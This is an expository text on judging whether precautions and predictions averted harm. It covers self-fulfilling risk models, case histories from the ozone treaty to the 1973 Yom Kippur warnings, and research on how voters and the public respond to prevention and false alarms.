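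The state retrained the models every year on the five most recent groups of pupils with known outcomes. For the 2020–21 model, three of those five groups had already received warnings. If the warnings worked, the later models would have learned to rate similar pupils as lower risk. An effect of about 5 points would have produced a far smaller bias than in the hospital example, and the bias would have developed more slowly because pupils' outcomes come four or five years after the forecast.

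Perdomo and colleagues doubt that the state needed individual forecasts. They built a second model that used only facts about schools and districts. Among the 11 per cent of pupils it ranked at highest risk, 68 per cent graduated, compared with 61 per cent in the group picked by a model that also used individual data. If help raises every pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it would be equally effective in either group. The school-based model would miss struggling pupils in good schools, but it needs less data and can be used to direct money to whole schools. Five schools accounted for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts.

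Wisconsin's education department, DPI, withdrew the forecasts on 12 October 2023, saying it wanted to explore tools that meet schools' current needs.

### Repairs and what they cost

The easiest improvement is to keep a record of every prediction. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that without such a record, analysts cannot work out how outcomes would change under a different model. Even with one, they usually cannot separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the facts behind it, because patients with the same facts always get the same prediction. Separating the two is easier if the predictions include some randomness or come as a few labels instead of a continuous score. Labels change abruptly while the underlying risk changes smoothly, which made the Wisconsin comparison possible.

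A holdout group gives more direct evidence. Liley and colleagues suggest leaving a random set of patients without a score in each period and training the next model on them. These patients would still receive the care that doctors give without an alert. If doctors recognised and treated half of the 40 per cent group without the model, 25 per cent of the holdout group would deteriorate, compared with 10 per cent of the patients with scores. In a holdout group of 200, about 30 extra patients would deteriorate, and the estimated rate of deterioration without scores would be accurate to within 6 percentage points. This harm would recur at every retraining, and the hospital would train each new model on only a small part of the available records.

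Withholding an alert to keep its effects out of the training data is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether the alert helps. Once a trial has shown that it saves lives, withholding it is much harder to justify.

Boeken and colleagues try to estimate what patients' risk would have been without a forecasting system, using records of patients for whom it was used. They prove that analysts cannot do this from forecasts and outcomes alone. But it becomes possible if the hospital also records the treatment, or whatever else the forecasts influence outcomes through, both before and after it introduces the system.

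Suppose doctors treated 50 per cent of the high-risk group before the alert and treat 90 per cent now, and that 10 per cent of treated patients and 40 per cent of untreated ones deteriorate. The risk without the alert is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40, or 25 per cent, which matches the holdout group. This estimate can be wrong because the rate for untreated patients comes from the few who still go untreated. If doctors leave out those who look healthiest and only 20 per cent of them deteriorate, the estimate drops to 15 per cent and the alert seems much less useful than it is.

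Another option is to keep the old model and add the new one. Doctors would treat a patient because the old model gives a risk of 40 per cent, then use the new model's 10 per cent as an estimate of the risk that remains after treatment. Nobody would mistake the lower number for a reason to stop treatment. However, Liley and colleagues find that adding models this way can push everyone towards the same level of risk, regardless of how much treatment that requires.

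Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing whether predictions affect outcomes before anyone trains a model. In their version of intervention testing, a coin toss decides which of two predictions each person gets, and the researchers compare the outcomes of the two groups. If α₀ and α₁ are the chances of the outcome under each prediction, the number of people needed in each group is about

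N = 3.84 · [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

This comes to 16 patients per group for the hospital's 40 and 10 per cent, and about 4,570 for 40 and 38 per cent. Both figures are low, because with groups of these sizes the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it requires roughly twice as many people.

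The test may be acceptable for uses such as product recommendations. In a hospital, it would mean telling doctors at random that some very sick patients are safe. This is worse than giving no forecast, because doctors might withdraw care they would otherwise have given. The simple version of the test also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way. If a warning helps half the patients and harms the other half equally, the average outcome will be the same with or without the warning, and the test will show no effect.

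## Simulations and case histories of disasters that never came

A hospital can test its alerts by withholding them from some patients, but nobody can set aside a control group when a predicted disaster threatens a whole country or the whole planet. Anyone judging whether early action averted such a disaster needs a substitute for the world without the action. This might be a mechanism that scientists have tested elsewhere, a comparable population that did not act, predictions written down beforehand or, for a war, the enemy's own plans. The reliability of these substitutes varies a lot from case to case.

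| Case | What stands in for the world without the action | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | A simulation based on separately tested chemistry | Strong on whether regulation mattered, weaker on dates and amounts |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Countries that hardly vaccinated anyone | Strong |
| Year 2000 bug | Countries that spent little, and predictions made beforehand | Moderate, because repairs in one country helped others |
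| Covid-19 lockdowns | A model fitted to the deaths it explains | Fair for all the measures together, poor for each one |
| Egypt and Israel, spring 1973 | Israeli minutes and Egyptian memoirs | Good on what Israel believed, weaker on what Egypt intended |

### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to phase out these and similar gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which governments never regulated the gases and production grew by 3 per cent a year.

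In that world, 17 per cent of the ozone present in 1980 is gone by 2020, and 67 per cent by 2065. Large losses at the poles last all year instead of one season. By 2060, the amount of skin-burning radiation in summer sunlight has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

The main reason to trust the simulation is that there is independent evidence for its chemistry. Chemists have measured the reactions in the laboratory, and atmospheric scientists have observed their effects over Antarctica. The treaty then provided another test, because ozone should recover if the gases decline. According to Live Science's *Climate Success Story*, Paul Newman told a scientific meeting that the gases were declining as expected and that ozone would return to its 1980 level by 2032. That date now looks too early. According to the United Nations ozone assessment of 2022, recovery was under way and was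 expected to be complete by about 2040 in most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

The recovery shows what happens when there is less CFC in the air, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen with far more CFC than anyone has observed. Chemistry also cannot show how fast production would have grown. At 3 per cent a year, production in 2065 would be about ten times what it was in 1987, while at 1 per cent it would only have doubled.

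In the simulation's most dramatic result, which is also the furthest from anything scientists have observed, ozone over the tropics stays level until about 2053 and then falls almost to zero within five years. Ozone loss elsewhere changes how air circulates, so more air rises over the tropics and cools. Eventually it gets cold enough there for the reactions that now cause the Antarctic ozone hole. These reactions are well understood, but nobody has observed them destroying ozone on this scale in the tropics, and the collapse surprised some of the researchers. All-geo's *It's official*, a blog post about the simulation, notes that the simulation leaves out how the extra CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases, would have warmed the sea surface.

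In the simulation, people go on making CFCs for decades while their skin burns faster and faster. It seems more likely that, without the 1987 treaty, governments would have agreed on one later, so the fairer comparison, as with early cash, is with late action rather than none. The 67 per cent is the damage from never regulating, which is probably more than the 1987 treaty itself averted. A late treaty would still have done much less good, because CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years. We can therefore be about as sure that regulation averted serious damage as anyone can be about an unobserved world.

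### Swine flu in 1976

Early in 1976, two recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected more than 200 soldiers, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). David Sencer headed the Centers for Disease Control at the time, and Donald Millar ran the vaccination programme. In March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the United States.

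The injections began in October, for a pandemic that never came. About 45 million people had received one by December, when the government stopped the programme because some of them had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

We can be confident that the vaccinations did not avert a pandemic. The virus caused no outbreak outside Fort Dix in the months before the first injection, even though those months included a whole winter in the southern hemisphere. About four Americans in five never received the vaccine. Above all, hardly anyone outside North America received it, and there was no pandemic there either. Vaccinating people in North America could not have protected other continents from a virus that was ready to spread around the world.

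This argument doesn't require knowing why the virus died out. It may have spread only because recruits were living close together in barracks, or it may never have passed easily between people. An evaluator can sometimes show that an action didn't avert an event without knowing why the event never happened.

The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome for every 100,000 people who received it, or about 450 cases. That was a lot of harm for protection against a virus that had disappeared, but it would have been small compared with the toll of a pandemic like the one in 1918, which killed about 650 of every 100,000 Americans. If the vaccine prevented every such death, and we count each case of the syndrome as a death and ignore money, then under the cost and loss rule a 1 in 650 chance of such a pandemic would have been enough to justify the injections.

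Krause (2006), in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, examines the data that officials had in 1976. The memory of the 1918 pandemic strongly influenced them, and they could not have known in March that the virus would disappear. Sencer and Millar argue that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. One would expect them to defend their own programme, but their argument is reasonable for a decision made in March.

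It is less convincing for October. A study for the US health secretary (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, 1978) criticises officials for committing to more than they had to at the time. They could have ordered the vaccine in the spring and waited for a second outbreak before injecting anyone. If the virus had come back, waiting would have delayed vaccination by some weeks. But each month without an outbreak made a pandemic less likely, while the risk from the injection stayed the same.

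### The year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. The Conversation puts the worldwide cost of preparing for this at about $300 billion. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, a magazine article written soon afterwards, gives a range of $200 billion to $500 billion, of which the United States spent $100 billion. Very little went wrong on the day. A video shop in New York charged a customer a $91,000 late fee, and the Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* mentions an American spy satellite that stopped working for a few days.

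People who think the Y2K bug was a hoax point out that Italy, Russia, South Korea and Paraguay apparently spent little preparing for it and did about as well as the United States. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) calls most of the spending unproductive or at least misdirected.

The comparison is stronger evidence because people had predicted its result and were wrong. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that most experts expected large organisations in English-speaking countries to be ready and the rest of the world to suffer badly. Governments advised their citizens not to travel to Italy or Russia and withdrew some of their embassy staff. Commentators also expected many small businesses to fail. Afterwards, according to Quiggin, everyone claimed victory. But if Italy had suffered widespread failures, defenders of the repairs would surely have used them as proof that the money was well spent, so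 they should accept the absence of such failures as evidence against their view.

Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, objects in a New Zealand Herald article by Chris Barton that countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam depended much less on computers. This may well be true of Vietnam, but it is hard to apply to Italy or South Korea.

The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) has a better explanation for Italy. The Italian and Spanish governments did less in public than the American and British ones, but large companies in both countries worked on the problem. Countries that started early also helped the late starters. When an American company repaired a program, for instance, its Italian customers could install the repaired version without finding the fault themselves. Italy's experience therefore shows how a country fares if it does little while others do a lot,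 and nobody has seen what would have happened if every country had done little.

In Holland's terms, some of the treatment also reached the comparison group. The 1976 vaccine did not have this problem because it hardly left the country. Software repairs can spread around the world, so comparing countries will make them look less useful than they were.

Another test partly avoids this difficulty. *An echo of Y2K* (Quiggin, writing as John Q, 2009) notes that many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they had finished their repairs, and had no serious trouble. This is good evidence about accounting software but much weaker evidence about a chip in a pump or a power station, which uses calendar dates rather than financial years.

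Much of the disagreement is about whether to repair programs before or after they fail. Small firms often found that they could write invoices by hand while they fixed a failed invoicing program. Under the cost and loss rule, such a firm should spend little on prevention, while a bank that would lose track of a million accounts should spend far more, even if a failure is less likely.

The market research company IDC estimated that exaggerated fears had cost the world 70 billion dollars. If the total was 300 billion, less than a quarter of it was wasted, whereas Quiggin thinks most of it was. Comparing countries doesn't settle which of them is right, but it does show that the predictions of disaster abroad were badly wrong, which counts against calling the whole effort a triumph. Still, the programs did contain the fault, and an uneventful New Year in Italy doesn't show that a large American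 bank could have safely left it unfixed.

Engineers could have gathered better evidence by setting the clocks on unrepaired computers to the last minute of 1999 and watching what happened. Many organisations did this to find faults in their own systems. But John Q complains that nobody made a serious scientific study of the problem, and that governments and companies relied on anecdotes and reports from consultants who stood to gain from the work. We would have learned more from testing a few thousand randomly chosen systems in 1997 than from all the comparisons of countries made since.

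### Covid-19 lockdowns

In June 2020, Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that government measures against Covid-19 had averted about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by 4 May. They studied five measures: encouraging people to keep their distance, telling the sick to isolate, closing schools, banning public events and ordering a full lockdown.

Their model works backwards from deaths. People who died of Covid-19 usually did so about three weeks after infection, so the number of deaths each day gives a rough picture of earlier infections. From this the model estimates R, the average number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. In a simplified form,

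R = R₀ · e^(−(α₁I₁ + α₂I₂ + … + α₅I₅))

where R₀ is the value before any measures, each I switches from 0 to 1 when a government introduces that measure, and each α is the measure's strength. Flaxman and colleagues found a large effect for lockdown, which they estimated had reduced R by 81 per cent, and no clear effect for the other four.

Kristian Soltesz and colleagues ran the original computer code under different assumptions and found that the results for individual measures were unreliable. They accepted that the measures had slowed the virus, but argued that the data could not show how much each one had contributed.

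In an invented example, a country closes schools on a Monday, bans public events on Thursday and orders a lockdown the following Monday, and R falls from 3.6 to 0.72. Perhaps the lockdown reduced R by 80 per cent and the other measures did nothing, or perhaps each of the three reduced it by about 42 per cent, which also gives 0.72. These explanations are hard to tell apart because they differ only in how fast infections grew during one week, and the deaths from that week are spread over the next month or more. Data from 11 countries help only a little, because most of the governments introduced their measures in quick succession and at about the same time as each other.

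Unlike the other ten countries, Sweden never ordered a lockdown, but the virus slowed there too. In the model, Sweden's ban on public events accounted for the slowdown, while the same ban had almost no effect in the other ten countries. It is hard to believe that banning public events works so much better in Sweden than in neighbouring Denmark.

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) published a formal reply, *Reply to: The effect of interventions on COVID-19*. They had already conceded part of the objection in their original paper, where they wrote that the measures came too close together to separate most of their effects and that only the effect of lockdown stood out. Soltesz and colleagues doubt that even the effect of lockdown stood out.

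The dispute matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to close schools next time, but it has much less effect on the 3.1 million figure, because both explanations of the invented country end with the same R and so with roughly the same number of deaths. A different weakness of the figure is that it assumes R would have stayed at its starting value without government measures, although many people would have stayed at home once the hospitals began to fill up. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged this and called their scenario without measures illustrative.

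In a textbook model of an epidemic, the result depends heavily on whether people are assumed to become more cautious on their own. If R starts at 3.8 and nobody changes their behaviour, the virus eventually infects about 98 per cent of the population. If people's own caution holds R at 1.5, it infects 58 per cent, and spreads much more slowly. Many of the deaths in the second case would come after 4 May, so the number averted by that date would be far smaller.

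The model also allows R to change only on the day a measure begins, so it attributes any fall in infections to government measures, including a fall that started because frightened people were already staying at home. The statistician Simon Wood reconstructed British infections from daily deaths without that restriction and concluded that infections had probably begun to fall before the first national lockdown.

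A virus that passes between people spreads more slowly when they meet less often, and Sweden had several times as many deaths per person that spring as Norway or Denmark, which did close down. The measures very probably averted many deaths, but 3.1 million is better read as the toll if neither governments nor anyone else had reacted.

### Israel and Egypt in 1973

In the spring of 1973, Israel's leaders received reports that Egypt was about to attack. The Jerusalem Post describes minutes of a meeting on 24 April at which Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, told ministers about warnings of war within a month. He did not believe them. According to INSS's *The Roots of the "Preconception" before the Yom Kippur War*, Zeira told the same meeting that Egypt knew it was militarily weaker and was very unlikely to open fire in May. Israel took several military measures that spring and called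 up some of its reserves. May passed without an attack. On 6 October, Egypt and Syria attacked and took Israel by surprise. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war that followed.

For a long time, the usual account in Israel and the West was that Egypt and Syria had been ready to attack in the spring and that Israel's preparations deterred them. By another account, Zeira was right and the spring warnings were a false alarm. If so, the mobilisation was in vain, and the generals had good reason to trust him the next time.

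Diplomats could also claim credit for preventing a war in the spring of 1973. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) says that negotiations had "seemingly averted" an Egyptian attack in May. The American statesman Henry Kissinger took credit for getting the Soviet Union to make Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wait until after a summit in June. *We Will be Two Ismails*, a chapter on Soviet and Egyptian policy that year, argues that Egypt and Syria had already settled on October, when they did attack. If so, neither Kissinger nor the Israeli army stopped a war in the spring.

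In *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), the historian Yoav Gelber found from the records of Israeli government and general staff meetings that the leaders did not regard war as imminent that spring. The army had called up reserves for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, and the other measures concerned the months and years ahead. The leaders had been alarmed by the arrival of Libyan and Iraqi warplanes in Egypt. Israeli intelligence had long assumed that Egypt would not fight until it could strike deep inside Israel, and the planes seemed to give it that ability.

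These records are far better evidence of Israel's motives than its leaders' recollections after a disastrous war, and they are strong evidence against the claim that Israel was deliberately making a show of force. But a parade can also frighten an enemy, so minutes from Jerusalem cannot show what Egypt would have done if the reserves had stayed at home.

Historians need evidence from the Egyptian side to judge whether Sadat planned to attack in May 1973, and much of what they have comes from memoirs. Gelber has used the memoir of Hafez Ismail, Sadat's national security adviser, which says that Sadat decided on 13 February 1973 to prepare for military action together with Syria. This makes it hard to maintain that Egypt was only bluffing, but it fits a plan for October just as well as a plan for May that Sadat dropped.

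Egyptian accounts need particular care because Egypt was deliberately deceiving Israel. Mansour (2023), in *Strategic deception in the October War*, describes a plan, in effect from October 1972, to convince Israel that Egypt had neither the means nor the will to fight. An Egyptian official looking back would naturally rather present the quiet spring as part of that plan than as a loss of nerve. Reports from the time are no more reliable. According to the Algemeiner's *Golda Meir*, an Israeli army investigation after the war found that Egypt and Syria had spread false information about how much they feared Israel.

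Israel's strength may still have changed what Egypt did. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) argues that Sadat respected that strength so much that he gave up on retaking all of Sinai and planned a smaller war that his army could manage. If so, Israel deterred the larger war it was expecting.

The spring alarm followed an earlier one. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes reports that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of that month. Prime Minister Golda Meir said then that a war "isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might". Sadat drew back, and nothing happened on the Suez Canal.

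Two alarms without an attack should have reassured Israel only slightly. Suppose an analyst at first thinks Sadat is equally likely to be bluffing or to be serious but waiting for a good moment. A bluffer never attacks, while a serious Sadat has, say, a one-in-five chance of attacking at each alarm. After two alarms without an attack, the probability that he is bluffing rises from 50 to 61 per cent. American analysts were much more certain. A report published on the day the war began said that neither side seemed "bent on initiating hostilities".

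Israel's review that spring had reached a better answer. It ended with the government ordering the army to be ready for war at the end of the summer, almost exactly when the war came. When the warnings returned in late September, the army did not act on the order.

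## Surveys and experiments on how people judge prevention

Historians have had half a century to work out whether Israel's alarm in the spring of 1973 was justified. Voters usually have to judge a precaution within a few years, with much less evidence.

When precautions work well, little harm follows, and people may conclude that there was never much danger. This is called the preparedness paradox, and defenders of the year 2000 computer repairs often cite it. A year without harm can still be a good reason to worry less if the precautions are imperfect. Suppose a town thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it faces a real danger, and that a real danger would have a 30 per cent chance of doing visible harm in a year despite the town's precautions. After a year without harm, the town should lower its estimate from 50 to 41 per cent. If the precautions would stop all harm, the estimate should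 stay at 50 per cent. The better the precautions are, the less a year without harm should reassure the town.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in about 3,100 American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. They estimate that a 1 per cent rise in relief spending nationwide, about $122 million, would win that party about 4,500 votes, or one vote per $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

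They also estimated that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about 6.7 million dollars, reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent, or 49.4 million dollars. Each dollar therefore saved about 7.37 dollars in that cycle, and about 15 dollars when later cycles are included, after allowing for interest and wear on the defences.

Later writers often quote the 15-dollar figure without its margin of error. Healy and Malhotra's standard error implies a range of roughly 3 to 27 dollars. The figure is also an average over past projects, and they note that the next project would probably save less if the government had already built the most urgent ones. Even at 3 dollars, preparedness would have been a good investment, although voters did not reward it.

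Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded disaster relief only when it was paid directly to individuals. Like preparedness spending, relief for public purposes such as clearing debris won no votes, although its results were visible. This supports the explanation that voters ignore preparedness because it rarely pays them directly, rather than because they cannot see what it prevented. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward such payments. The results also gave little support to the idea that voters are just impatient, since relief paid in the year before the election won about as many votes as relief paid over three years.

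Project Impact may have been an exception. In the late 1990s, it gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and residents in preparing for disasters. The Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9 points better between 1996 and 2000 in the counties involved than elsewhere. Other differences between the counties could explain this, but it would make sense for people to reward a project they had heard of and helped to run.

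### What people say they want

An election result cannot show whether voters dislike prevention or just don't know about it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. When they had to choose a priority, 69 per cent chose prevention and 20 per cent relief. When asked about disaster spending before the survey had mentioned either idea, 30 per cent brought up prevention in their own words and 33 per cent relief. A second survey in 2023, when fewer people were thinking about Covid-19, gave similar results.

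The same survey described an imaginary governor running for re-election. Some versions of the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, while others had not increased spending. Spending more on prevention increased support for the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 points for prevention and by 1.5 points for relief.

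People may be more generous in a survey than in a polling booth, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state referendums. Voters approved 82 per cent of the disaster-preparedness measures that legislatures put to them at general elections, compared with 75 per cent of all measures that legislatures put to them at those elections. This is encouraging, but there were only 11 preparedness measures, and two more defeats would have lowered the rate to 64 per cent. Supporters may also have waited for a good moment. California voters approved billions of dollars for flood defences in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, and the official argument for the measure mentioned the hurricane.

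Researchers sometimes disagree about what counts as public support for preparedness. In an earlier survey by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, the median respondent gave 48 per cent of a 100-million-dollar budget to preparedness and slightly more to relief. Bechtel and Mannino set out to explain public opposition to preparedness, but Gilens and colleagues cite the same figure as evidence of support, because the government gives preparedness a far smaller share. Gilens and colleagues' reading seems better, at least for judging whether voters would accept more spending on preparedness than they get now.

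The surveys and the election results can both be right, because everyone in the survey learned what the governor had spent, whereas few voters know what their county spent on drainage. Politicians may also misjudge the public. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) found in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators typically think that people care more about relief, according to *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicise a flood wall, so voters don't hear about it and can't reward it.

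In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that officials should feel emboldened to invest more in prevention. His advice is reasonable if officials also tell people what they are doing. But the survey questions were about spending in general and didn't specify whether a disaster had followed. The results therefore don't show whether people would still support prevention after being taxed for it and going ten years without a disaster, which is when the preparedness paradox should appear.

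### Why rational voters might punish prevention

Voters could want prevention, know they are getting too little of it, and still vote against a politician who provides more. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) show how this can happen in a formal model where voters are fully rational but cannot observe politicians' motives.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that one mayor in ten takes bribes from companies that build flood walls and the rest are honest. A corrupt mayor always wants to build. If honest mayors build only when a wall is needed, say half the time, then 18 per cent of the mayors who build are corrupt. An untested challenger has only a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, so voters have a reason to replace any mayor who builds. Honest mayors who want to stay in office then build less often. If they build only one time in ten, 53 per cent of the mayors who build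 are corrupt, and voters have even more reason to be suspicious.

In the end no mayor builds the wall, not even the corrupt ones, who also want to keep their jobs. Since all mayors behave alike, voters have no reason to prefer a challenger and nearly always re-elect the incumbent. Voters know the town needs a wall, but if one mayor built it, they would suspect her of taking bribes and vote her out. Gailmard and Patty's model has the same outcome, with too little prevention, very high re-election rates and punishment for anyone who spends more.

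Some experimental evidence suggests that distrust of leaders makes people reluctant to pay for prevention. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2023), in *Who Do You Trust?*, simulated a disaster in an economic game to test whether this reluctance comes from finding the problem too complex or from expecting leaders to behave badly. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* reports that people are less willing to pay when leaders seem to benefit from the decision. The study's title suggests that institutions that constrain leaders can help.

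The survey by Gilens and colleagues is evidence against the model. People with little trust in government still preferred prevention to relief, and respondents did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to favour relief. Respondents also rewarded the imaginary governor for spending more, although the model predicts that they would punish her. But an imaginary governor has no friends or relatives who could profit from the spending, so the survey may have given people little reason to think about her motives.

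### When nobody learns whether prevention was needed

Even an honest politician has a problem if nobody can tell afterwards whether the danger was real. *To Act or not to Act?* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020) models a politician who can pay to prevent a disaster and cares only about re-election. A competent politician knows the true risk, r, and an incompetent one knows only the average risk. If the politician acts, there is a probability y that voters never learn whether the disaster would have happened. For example, a flood gate that holds back all the water may leave no trace of how high the river rose.

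Suppose that voters ask only whether the policy seems to have been right. A politician who does nothing keeps her job if no disaster comes, which has probability 1 − r. If she acts, she keeps it if the danger was real, or if it was not real and nobody finds out. That has probability r + (1 − r)y. Acting is therefore the safer choice for her when

r > (1 − y)/(2 − y)

When it is unclear whether a politician needed to act, voters give her the benefit of the doubt, because competent politicians act when the risk is high and so the action is a sign of danger.

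If prevention costs 20 per cent of the loss from a disaster, the cost and loss rule says that she should act when the risk is above 20 per cent. The formula gives a different threshold in most cases:

| Chance that voters never learn whether action was needed | Risk at which a competent politician acts | Compared with the 20 per cent that voters want |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Far too little prevention |
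| 50% | 33% | Too little |
| 75% | 20% | About right |
| 90% | 9% | Too much |

This is nearly the opposite of the preparedness paradox. Invisible success makes politicians more willing to act, because nobody can prove that they wasted money. Voters get too little prevention when false alarms are easy to recognise. But much depends on how people judge unclear cases. If voters start out hostile to spending, they may see unclear cases as waste, and the formula may no longer hold.

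Fishman and Klunover prove that voters in the model do worse if they try to work out whether the politician is competent instead of looking only at results. An incompetent politician doesn't know the true risk, so she does the same thing every time. Suppose she always acts, a competent politician acts half the time, and half of all politicians are competent. Then only a third of those who act are competent, and voters who notice this will vote them out. Competent politicians can avoid looking incompetent only by ignoring what they know, so both types must behave identically, either always acting or never acting.

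The proof depends on politicians caring only about re-election, but real politicians presumably also care about floods. Still, it is a reason not to assume that more sophisticated voters would get better policy.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Psychologists usually treat judging a decision by its result as an error, which they call outcome bias. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of decisions that other people had made under uncertainty, along with the outcomes. In one case, a doctor decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and lengthen his life, but it kills 8 per cent of patients. Students rated decisions like this as better thought out when the patient lived than when he died, although they knew everything relevant that the doctor had known. The students Baron and Hershey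 asked about this said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

In a 2023 replication with 692 people online, those who read about a success gave ratings about 0.8 standard deviations higher than those who read about a failure, compared with about 0.2 in the original experiment. An effect this large means that about 79 per cent of people who read about a success would give a higher rating than the average person who read about a failure.

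Baron and Hershey also tested gambles in which students could see what the rejected option would have paid. Students judged a choice more favorably when the rejected option turned out badly. This matters for prevention because the rejected option is doing nothing, and people often can't see how that would have turned out. After an evacuation like the Dutch one in 1995, they can see that staying at home would have been safe, so outcome bias should make them judge the officials who ordered it more harshly. After a patrol, people can only guess what would have happened without it, so an official who averts a burglary gets credit if they believe a burglar was coming and looks wasteful if they don't.

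### Near misses

People also draw the wrong lesson from their own luck. In 2011, Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin used imaginary hurricanes to test how people respond to near misses, which they defined as events that could well have ended in disaster but by luck did not. In their first study, people deciding whether to buy flood insurance were less likely to buy it if they had read that earlier storms had done no damage than if they had no such information. This was true both of the general public and of people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters.

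A house that has survived several storms may be sturdier than most, so some reassurance would be reasonable. This reasoning applied less in the second study, where researchers told people the probability of damage and asked them to decide whether to evacuate before a hurricane. Information about a near miss still made them much less willing to leave.

The same researchers found in 2012 that people became more cautious after a near miss, instead of less, when its description emphasized how close the disaster had come. The Dutch reaction to the high water of 1995 fits this pattern, since the authorities called it a near disaster and then paid for wider floodplains. An agency whose warning is followed by a lucky escape can therefore do some good by explaining what nearly happened. But it will be tempted to describe every false alarm as a narrow escape, and if it does, people may stop believing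 it.

### Whether false tornado alarms make people ignore warnings

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and forecasters have long worried that these will lead people to stop taking shelter when warned.

Using casualty records, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio, after adjusting for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. They concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, because the harm from the extra false alarms would roughly cancel the benefit of the extra detections.

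Casualty records can't show why more people died, and surveys of how people respond to warnings have had conflicting results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues reported four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, in which the county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people would protect themselves. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they would take shelter.

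Both groups found only a weak relation between the local false alarm ratio and what people believed it to be. This makes a simple cry-wolf explanation hard to defend, because people can hardly lose trust in warnings over a ratio they misjudge. False alarms might still influence habits without anyone keeping count. Or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way, perhaps in having tornadoes that are harder to detect and give people less time to react.

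In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved both the decisions and people's willingness to follow the advice. Salting roads in a game is very different from responding to a tornado warning, but the result suggests that a weather service may gain more from stating how uncertain a warning is than from slightly reducing false alarms.

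The casualty study implies that a false alarm can lead to deaths later, which would raise ΔC, the extra cost of acting in vain in the cost and loss rule. The surveys suggest that this increase may be small. An agency shouldn't raise its trigger for this reason without first checking how people in its area respond to false alarms.

### Holding officials to the forecast and the rule

If people judge decisions by outcomes that depend partly on luck, the obvious remedy is to judge an official by what she knew at the time. A reviewer would check the forecast, what the rule required and whether she followed it. Pre-agreed triggers make this fairly easy, because the agency has already written down the forecast level and the action it requires. Whether or not the flood comes, the official has done her job if she acts at the trigger and failed if she ignores it.

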